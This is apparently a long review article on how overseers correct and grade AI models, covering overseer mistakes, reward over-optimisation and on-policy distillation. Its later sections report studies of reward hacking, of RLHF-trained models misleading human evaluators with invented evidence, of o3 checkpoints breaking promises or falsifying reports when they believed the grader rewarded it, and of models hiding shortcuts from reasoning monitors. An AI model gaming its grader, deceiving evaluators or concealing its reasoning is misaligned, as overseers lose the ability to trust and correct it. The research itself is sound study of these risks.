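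A model grader is much cheaper, and it can agree with experts nearly as often as they agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues' automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

The five-to-one ratio from the translation study doesn't apply to models, whose costs depend mainly on how much text they read and write. A grader that outputs only a number is very cheap, but one that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before scoring can cost more than a teacher that writes a 200-token correction. Graders also have to run more often, since a method that compares eight attempts at a problem needs eight grades, while a correction needs one response.

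If the overseer uses ten times as much compute to grade an output as the policy uses to write it, writing and grading every output takes 11 times as much compute as writing alone. If the overseer instead grades one output in ten and a small reward model scores the rest, the total falls to about twice the compute of writing alone.

Model overseers may also skip checks that don't seem worthwhile. Lijo had a model check short business briefs, each with nine figures, and gave it an error rate for the model that drafted them. When the stated rate was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

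A person can also find the errors and leave a model to fix them. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, had professional translators mark the wrong words in translations of software documentation. A 13-billion-parameter model then revised the translations. In a sample of 100 heavily revised sentences, its changes to the marked words were right 67% of the time, compared with 32% when it had to find the errors itself. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, changed 78% of the marked words with the marks and 77% without them. The marks mainly reduced its changes to words that were already right.

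## What mistakes do overseers make when they correct and when they grade?

Overseers make mistakes with every kind of feedback, and the harm depends partly on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose an overseer picks the better of two replies 70% of the time and errs at random the rest of the time. A majority of three such overseers is right 78% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. But if they all favour longer replies, 25 of them will make the same mistake as one. A reward model similarly averages over many similar pairs. More data mostly makes up for random errors, but the model learns systematic errors as if they were what the overseer wanted.

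Much the same is true of corrections. If overseers make different typing errors, the right word is still the most common target, but if they share a misconception, the model learns it.

### Mistakes in corrections

People who can do a task reasonably well may still be bad at correcting an AI's attempts at it. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people experienced in remote control supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers trained a strong reference policy and used it to estimate how many steps from the goal each action left the robot. On average, a correction left it 3.16 times as far away as the reference policy's choice would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further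 from the goal than when they began.

Some of these corrections followed a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side. A robot that copies them may learn parts of two incompatible plans. The researchers' method therefore gives corrected actions a bonus reward to encourage the robot to try them, but what it keeps depends on whether it succeeds at the task. In simulations, copying corrections worked well when the overseer was perfect, but the bonus method did best when the overseer was weaker.

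Checking text also takes skill. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of people accepted it.

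An overseer who starts from a draft may also adopt its mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the other half, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). People who liked AI and automation missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

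AI advice can also sway experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 judgements by pathology experts who received AI advice after making their own estimates. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether a measurement was above a threshold in 38 cases, while good advice led them to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

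*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that omissions in a draft are harder to spot than false statements because they leave nothing on the page to correct. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication in 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. Six drafts had omissions, but when the doctors wrote those notes themselves, they left out the same details 58% of the time, so they may not have mattered much.

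Overseers also change things that were fine, like the translators who corrected nearly every sentence. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that the number of edits experts made to scientific writing depended on whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A model trained on these corrections learns the editor's habits along with the real improvements.

### Stepping in late

An overseer has to decide when to take over from a robot as well as what to do. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the overseer takes over just before it crashes, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. In the paper's driving experiments, people sometimes reacted too slowly, and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover.

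The researchers measured the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, a method in which the overseer chooses when to take over. They used a program as the overseer and the same amount of data each time. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

One remedy is to ask overseers afterwards how late they stepped in, on a four-point scale that runs from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened. The learner uses these answers to estimate which of its earlier actions were to blame. On a simulated highway with human overseers, 34% of runs with this method ended in a crash or a similar failure, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Some of this gain came from additional unsupervised runs. Without them, the failure rate was 50%.

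*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices intervened earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. An expert's corrections may therefore be better but miss the start of the problem.

The timing of a correction is also weak evidence that the action just before it was poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that this action was about as good as the robot's actions at other times. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene as depending on what the person would do, what they expect the robot to do, and the effort of stepping in. On this view, a person may leave a poor action alone because fixing it isn't worth the effort, or because they expected the robot to do something better.

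### Mistakes in grades

People comparing replies tend to favour longer ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites this finding from several collections of preference labels, but in the data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred replies were only slightly longer on average. Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify even a slight bias. Removing the effect of length is also risky, because a longer reply is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which two methods for removing it more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer reply.

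People may also reward a reply for agreeing with them. Earlier research found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people would prefer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that people often preferred the more validating reply in two sets of preference labels, but often preferred a less validating one in a third. The paper concludes that the bias depends on the claims, the users and the instructions given to annotators. A developer therefore can't assume that a new set of labels has the same bias as an old one.

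The evidence about confidence is weaker. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that voters may favour confident replies or vote without reading both answers carefully, but it doesn't measure either bias.

Overseers' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on pairs of models that had stayed the same. The share of people who voted that both replies were bad rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month. Anyone tracking these models separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 were getting worse. Stricter standards affect a choice between two replies less than a pass-or-fail grade, because the overseer applies them to both replies.

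One person's judgments can also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated the same research idea twice, and the reliability of their ratings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. The AI-generated ideas they saw in between may have changed their sense of what counts as good. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), people labelling images were right 94.9% of the time on average, but 18 of them became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

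Model overseers don't get tired, but other information in the prompt can influence them. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a model judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier evaluation. A developer who shows a second grader the first one's verdict may therefore get the same mistake twice.

### Praise for improvement

A person teaching a beginner may praise work that they would criticise from an expert. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. People watched three runs and graded every step on a scale from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise). In the first two runs, the dog walked straight through the green squares, took a safe but slow route, or took the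 best route. In the third run, it always took the slow route.

People praised or punished the same action depending on what the dog had done before. The first step of that third run was the same for everyone, but its average grade was 9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green squares, −10.8 if it had been taking the best route, and −18.3 if it had already been taking the slow route.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such grades resemble the advantage of an action:

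A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is how well things will go if the learner takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is how well things will go if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the slow route 6 and the best route 10. The slow route's advantage is 6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares and −4 for one that always takes the best route. For a dog that already takes the slow route, it is 0. The formula doesn't fit the experiment perfectly, because people gave that dog a clearly negative grade.

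Grades like these are useful if the training method treats them as comments on the current policy. The researchers' algorithm, COACH, uses each grade as the weight on the action, so any praise makes the action more probable. An older method, TAMER, treats grades as examples of a fixed score. In one test, the researchers gave a TAMER robot a lot of praise for staying still near a ball, and later gave it a smaller amount for doing the same thing. The smaller reward made the robot rate staying still below moving forward, so it moved forward. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can also learn poor behaviour, and proposes a version that provably converges.

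A reward model could have the same problem as TAMER if it learned from scores collected at different stages of training, because it would treat early and late scores as if they were on the same scale.

### When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what happens when the same unreliable overseer supplies both demonstrations and comparisons. In most of their experiments, the overseer was a small language model. They trained one version on correct answers to half the problems, then had it write demonstrations, some of them wrong, for the other half. They trained another version to choose the better of two answers, and it also made mistakes. A larger model then learned from both kinds of feedback.

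The tasks were school maths problems, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. The overseers had 2 billion or 7 billion parameters, and the learners had 7 billion or 70 billion.

After supervised fine-tuning on the flawed demonstrations, the larger model beat its overseer on every task, probably because it drew on what it had learned before fine-tuning and copied only some of the errors. It still did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, so it had learned many of the mistakes.

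Several rounds of DPO on the comparisons, which should have helped to correct these mistakes, added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse. This happened even though the researchers used only the 15% of comparisons the overseer was most confident about. In one maths experiment, accuracy after a round of DPO was 36% with these comparisons and 32% with all of them. DPO improved the model when the comparisons were perfect, even if the demonstrations had been flawed.

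Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to the penalty on moving away from the starting model. Suppose that model gives a correct answer a probability of 5% and a mistake 95%, and the comparisons put the correct answer 1 point ahead. Under the formula for the ideal policy, where β is the strength of the penalty, the correct answer's probability rises to 60% if β is 0.3 but only to 7% if β is 3. Now suppose the model gives each answer 50%, and faulty comparisons put the mistake 1 point ahead. The correct answer's probability falls to 3% if β is 0.3, but only to 42% if β is 3. A penalty strong enough to limit the damage from bad comparisons therefore prevents good ones from correcting the model. In the maths experiments, a weak penalty worked best with perfect comparisons, while only a strong one gave any improvement with unreliable comparisons.

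Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train a separate model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it didn't see.
4. Ask the overseer to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset, starting with the most confident choices.
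6. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the updated dataset, then repeat.

The models answer prompts from the other half because they tend to reproduce mistakes they were trained on. Suppose that in 150 cases the new answer is right and the demonstration is wrong, and in another 150 the reverse is true. An overseer who chooses correctly 60% of the time fixes 90 demonstrations and spoils 60, for a net gain of 30. If instead only the new answer were right in 100 cases and only the demonstration in 200, the same overseer would fix 60 and spoil 80, for a net loss of 20. The method therefore needs both an overseer who chooses better than chance and models whose answers are at least roughly as good as the demonstrations.

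Label refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. Retraining from scratch let the model change a great deal without over-optimising against the comparisons. At worst, a wrong comparison adds one more bad demonstration to a dataset that already has many. Performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations without using the comparisons, so the comparisons were still necessary.

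The researchers then tested the idea with online workers under time limits. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", a machine learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker later chose the model's correct explanation over that one. Over two rounds, label refinement again improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did. DPO improved the model slowly when the penalty was strong, and quickly but only briefly when it was weak.

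These results don't show that preference training in general fails with unreliable overseers. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, which uses a fixed batch of comparisons in each round. They did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. The learners are mid-sized by current standards. The hurried workers were also fairly good at comparing answers, so the human study provides more evidence about bad demonstrations than about bad grades. Someone short of time may also make different mistakes from someone who doesn't understand the task.

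### Modelling what the overseer believed

Some wrong grades are reasonable judgements of what the overseer mistakenly believes happened. In an early experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that if the learner knew what the overseer believed, it could interpret the praise as being for grasping the ball.

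They describe behaviour as a list of features, each present to some degree, and assume that the overseer places a fixed value on each feature. Then

grade given = Σ (strength of the feature the overseer believes is present) × (value of the feature)

true value = Σ (strength of the feature actually present) × (value of the feature)

Suppose two programs both work and both have a security flaw. The overseer notices the flaw in the first program and grades it −3, but misses the flaw in the second and grades it 2. If the learner is designed as though the overseer saw everything, it has two conflicting grades for the same features, and its best estimate is their average, −0.5. With information about what the overseer noticed, the learner can infer that working adds 2 to a program's grade and a security flaw subtracts 5, and so correct the second program's grade to −3.

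This works only if the overseer notices the flaw at least some of the time. If they never do, their grades fit a value of +5 for security flaws just as well as −5, and the learner may reward the flaws. Lang and Forré prove that the true values can be recovered if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the overseer has believed they saw.

The harder problem is finding out what the overseer believed. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable model's internal representations to describe what actually happened. A modified version of the same model would stand in for the overseer. This could be the model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier copy from before training was complete. The developer would learn the value of each feature using the second model's representations, then apply those values to the first model's. The paper is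 theoretical and doesn't test this proposal, and Lang and Forré call simulating the overseer's beliefs the most speculative part.

### Finding the mistakes

Asking two overseers to judge the same work reveals many random errors. Comparing grades is simpler than comparing corrections, because two good edits of the same email can be quite different. The overseers also need to work independently. Beck and colleagues warn that when everyone has seen the same draft, agreement can make labels look better than they are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that working conditions can push all the annotators in the same direction.

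A model can provide the second opinion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled texts before seeing a model's labels, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. In the disputed texts, the labels people had applied were usually right, but people had missed about half the cases for many labels. Comparing independent work can therefore reveal omissions, which are hard to see in a single draft.

Having an overseer judge the same item again shows whether the overseer's standards have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* used votes on other unchanged models to estimate each month's shift in standards. Subtracting that shift reduced the apparent decline from 1.4 points a month to 0.19. Repetition won't reveal a stable bias, though, because the overseer will make the same error each time. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of errors that graders miss in medical answers, had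 GPT-4.1 grade the same answers again on another day and found no significant change, but any blind spots would have affected both rounds of grading.

Items with known answers can reveal errors that overseers share and make consistently. For corrections, a developer can mix drafts containing planted faults with drafts that are already correct, as Beck and colleagues did, to measure missed errors and needless changes separately. For grades, the developer can pad one of two identical replies and see which the overseer prefers. Easy test questions are less useful because they mainly detect inattention. Ye and colleagues, for example, screened their workers with questions such as how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry". *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes annotators who passed such checks even though their accuracy varied over the session.

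## Can a model exploit the feedback it is trained on?

The damage from an overseer's mistakes depends on how training uses the feedback. A model that copies an overseer repeats the overseer's errors at about the rate they occur. A model trained to maximise a score tries many outputs and produces more of whatever scores best, so it tends to find the outputs the grader overrates, even if they are very rare. This can happen without the model intending it or knowing that the grader is wrong, because the training process itself selects for high-scoring outputs.

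### One overrated reply in a hundred

Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of 100 replies to a question. Eighty are mediocre and worth 0 points, and 19 are good and worth 2. The last one cites an impressive study that doesn't exist. It is worth 0, but the grader doesn't check the citation and gives it 4. The grader scores the other 99 correctly.

If an overseer makes up a study in 1% of their demonstrations, a model that copies them will do so about 1% of the time. If the model is instead trained on the overseer's grades, the formula for the ideal policy in RLHF multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(grade / β) and then rescales the results, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

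| β | Chance of a good reply | Chance of the overrated reply | Average grade | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 51% | 20% | 1.82 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 73% | 3.42 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 99% | 3.99 | 0.01 |

Training helps at first, because most of what the grader rewards is good. As the penalty weakens, the average grade keeps rising, but the true value peaks and then collapses. Training with a grader that is right about 99 replies in 100 eventually produces a model that almost always cites the fake study. A developer who sees only the grades would think the last row was the best. A strong penalty prevents the collapse but also limits what the model can learn from good grades, which is why DPO learned so little from unreliable comparisons.

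A model trained to copy demonstrations only roughly matches the overseer's error rate. In experiments by Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, a larger model trained on flawed demonstrations made fewer mistakes than the overseer that wrote them. On long tasks, the model can make more mistakes than the overseer, because one copied mistake can lead it into situations where it makes others. If the developer always uses the model's most probable answer, a mistake the overseer makes 60% of the time can also become one the model makes every time. Still, training a model to copy does not select for errors that the overseer would fail to notice.

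### Over-optimisation

This problem is older than language models. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game, which gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, or earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend.

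Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality falls when a language model trains against an imperfect reward model. This required more reliable grades than people could supply, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human graders. It labelled pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

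They tried two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, writes n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, the large model's score changed by roughly

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling

d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

where a is how quickly optimisation helps at first and b is how quickly the small reward model's errors catch up. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks when d is a/(2b) and is back where it started when d is a/b. Halving b therefore doubles both the distance the policy can usefully move and the improvement at the peak. Larger reward models and more labels both helped. In this set-up, the KL penalty didn't improve the true score a policy reached at a given distance. It had much the same effect as stopping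 early.

The large reward model was more consistent than people are, and the language models are now old, so the exact curves may not hold for human feedback or newer models. But the problem has persisted. Ye and Benton's story-writing model began to over-optimise against a score-only grader within 200 steps. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, describes models trained in four environments, each with a different loophole: rules that applied only in certain contexts, a measure that stood in for the real goal, a reward the model could tamper with, and work the model graded itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

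The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning will spread. It uses two quantities, which are how common a behaviour is before training and how much better it scores than the alternatives. An equation of this type, in its simplest form, is

log-odds after t steps = log-odds at the start + k × g × t

The log-odds of a behaviour with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The constant k measures how fast the training procedure learns, and g is how much higher the behaviour is graded than the alternatives, in standard deviations of the grades for that prompt.

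Suppose k × g is 0.1. A behaviour that starts at a probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.6 and reaches 50% after 46 steps. One that starts at 0.01% has log-odds of −9.2 and takes 92 steps. The second behaviour is 100 times rarer but takes only twice as long, so a developer can't assume that a rare exploit will stay rare. If the starting probability is zero, the log-odds are minus infinity and no amount of training on scores will raise them. Scores therefore can't reinforce good behaviour that a model never shows, but a demonstration can supply it.

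The Beam developers estimated the learning constant from a single run, then used the equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. When they changed the reward function, the equation also predicted how much misbehaviour would fall. This helps people who already know which behaviours the grader overrates, but the equation does not distinguish deserved high grades from undeserved ones.

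### Convincing the evaluator

People overrate some outputs too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training leads models to produce such outputs. Their models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs to solve coding problems. People had a few minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the right answers.

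After RLHF, people approved of more outputs, but the models weren't correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for answers to questions about a passage and by 18.3 points for programs.

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and made consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that people wrote. Nobody had trained the models to deceive. A detection method that had worked on deliberately deceptive models failed to pick out these wrong answers, perhaps because the models had no plan to deceive.

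The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time would have caught more of the errors. But developers who collect thousands of labels also have to limit the time spent on each. The study is good evidence that evaluators' approval can rise without the work improving, and that the evaluators may not notice.

### Learning what the grader wants

Unlike the program that steered the boat in circles, which had no representation of its grader, a language model has learned a good deal about how developers train models, so it can reason about what its grader is likely to reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking. Suppose a coding model could pass its tests by writing the expected answers directly into the program. If it holds back only because a grader would probably catch it, it is seeking reward but not hacking.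 It is doing both if it writes in the answers because it concludes that the grader won't catch it.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that wants to do the task properly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, get around this by changing what the model believes about its grader. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences. For a style f, the measure is

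rate of f when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of f when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. An earlier version that described only one authority's preferences didn't work because models assumed the other authorities would agree.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training.

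They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a made-up European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

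Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

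| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer would normally create the right-hand condition, by rewarding honesty and then testing for it. In that condition, the late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one. Only the other condition shows that its honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader's preferences. The late checkpoint showed a similarly large difference between the conditions on a second task, which gave it an incentive to falsify reports to regulators.

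Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps just by drawing attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, but concluded that this didn't adequately explain the trend. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the results don't show how the released o3 behaves.

Two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to reward-hack gave further support. The average shift towards the grader's preferred code style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, note that Redwood also thought the second model had learned to reward-hack less strongly. They also give a simpler example from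 a late o3 checkpoint, which answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on a different model, the open model Olmo 3. vigji compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards and didn't find the effect. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on the amount or kind of training. For now, the evidence that ordinary capability training makes a model side with its grader comes from a single run.

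Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the variety of training may matter. Its framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

If a developer divides training equally among 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced in at most 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all of it. *Physics of RL*, an online post, reaches a similar conclusion using a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is varied enough. The o3 results can't test this prediction because they compare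 earlier and later points in one run, without varying how diverse the training was.

If the prediction is right, developers have a problem, because varied training is also a standard way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks.

### Penalising a model for admitting to shortcuts

Developers can often spot reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning, but penalising that reasoning can make the hacking harder to spot. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning by accident. Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

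Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can train it to take the shortcut silently. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, and a shortcut always gets a reward of 1. If the developer subtracts 1 whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut, a shortcut it mentions gets 0, which is worse than an honest attempt. A shortcut it doesn't mention still gets 1, the highest of the three rewards.

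Google gives this accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In an earlier, planned experiment, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) penalised a model on coding tasks when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model hid its intentions and kept cheating at a substantial rate. The researchers advise against putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning. Such a penalty leaves many of the shortcuts in place and removes the easiest way to find them.

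### Can a model exploit corrections?

Training on corrections alone gives a model much less to exploit. Interactive correction rewards the model for matching the overseer's action, but not for reaching a state where the overseer is easy to please.

When overseers correct a model's outputs, the errors they miss stay in the training data. Suppose 10% of a model's figures contain altered digits and another 10% break a reporting rule. Overseers catch 82% of the altered digits but only 31% of the broken rules, as people did in *Bias in the Loop*. If the model copies the checked figures exactly, and the overseers add no errors of their own, then after three rounds of checking and retraining 0.06% of figures have altered digits and 3.3% break the rule. Almost all the remaining errors are broken rules, but both kinds have become rarer. If overseers graded the figures instead, and breaking the rule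 made a figure look more plausible, training could make that error more common.

Scoring outputs by how much the user edits them brings back the incentive to find outputs the overseer overrates. Suppose one draft report misspells a client's name, and the user fixes three letters. Another uses the wrong sales figure, and twelve paragraphs of analysis depend on it. A user with a meeting in five minutes may send the second report unedited, and it would then get the better score. Training on this score could favour text that looks finished, because people check it less, or text that is tedious to change, because people give up.

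This argument is untested, since Misra and colleagues left cost learning out of their experiments. The part about human behavior has some support, since programmers put little effort into fixing generated code that did the wrong thing. The closest observed case of a model exploiting such a signal is Cursor's coding agent, which learned to ask questions to avoid penalties for risky edits.

DPO on edits has a milder version of the problem. An unedited draft produces no update, so training doesn't directly reward the model for discouraging edits. But drafts lose probability when users edit them, so text that is hard to correct may persist because users leave it alone.

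A draft can also influence the person correcting it. Researchers have observed this in people, such as the doctor who left an invented splint in a patient's notes. The claim that a model could learn to influence its overseers on purpose, however, rests only on argument. Training a model to copy their corrections doesn't directly reward it for influencing them. A developer would create that incentive by also scoring the model on how rarely people correct it, as a company might do to show that its product was improving. A model that already had its own goals might influence its overseers without such a reward, but that would be a reason to distrust the model under any kind of feedback.

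The best-documented weakness of copying is that a model can learn the style of good work without its quality. Thinking Machines cites *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. These models learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Human evaluators at first rated them as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data didn't cover heavily.

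The training loss helps explain this. In an answer of 200 tokens, perhaps five contain the facts that make it right. A model can greatly lower its loss by predicting the other 195 well, and an evaluator who judges by tone may not notice that the five are wrong. The copy can fool the evaluator, although its training, unlike over-optimisation, doesn't select for errors the evaluator will miss.

### Is on-policy distillation "unhackable"?

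In on-policy distillation, a teacher model rates every token the student writes. Thinking Machines calls the objective "unhackable" because "low KL always corresponds to a high probability of desirable behavior" by the teacher's ratings. KL is the divergence from student to teacher, which training is meant to reduce. If it reached zero on everything the student might write, the student would behave exactly like the teacher, including its faults. In practice it doesn't reach zero, so the claim depends on whether partly reducing the divergence also improves the student's work.

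On-policy distillation often works, but Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found several ways it can fail. In one example, a student got stuck repeating the same text, and the teacher kept giving the repeated tokens a high probability. This makes sense, because once a passage has appeared several times, the most likely continuation is another repetition. The teacher would probably not have started the loop, but the common form of distillation uses only the probability the teacher gives each token, given all the tokens before it.

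A hypothetical example shows how a loop can look like progress. Suppose a student's ordinary writing averages −0.2 per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens scores −200. Another answer scores at the same rate for 100 tokens, loses 3 points as it enters a loop, and then repeats itself for 899 tokens at −0.01 each. Its total is about −32, so the teacher rates it much higher than the ordinary answer even though it is useless.

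Common implementations update each token using only its own score, so they don't train the student to enter a loop for the better scores that follow. They also do little to get it out of one. Including later scores would account for each token's effect on what follows, but Fu and colleagues found that this made training noisier and less stable.

Another fault comes from the way models divide text into tokens. The student might split the marker that opens its reasoning into different tokens from those the teacher would use. The teacher then gives one of those tokens a low probability, which lowers the student's score even though both models would have written the same marker.

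Fu and colleagues mainly address this by comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities for several tokens that are likely under the teacher, rather than only for the token the student wrote. They also stop the student from sampling very improbable tokens, and can ignore the markers that cause problems. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

| Model or training method | Accuracy |
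|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 36.4% |
| The same, ignoring troublesome markers | 40.7% |
| Comparing several tokens | 41.7% |
| Teacher | 56.0% |

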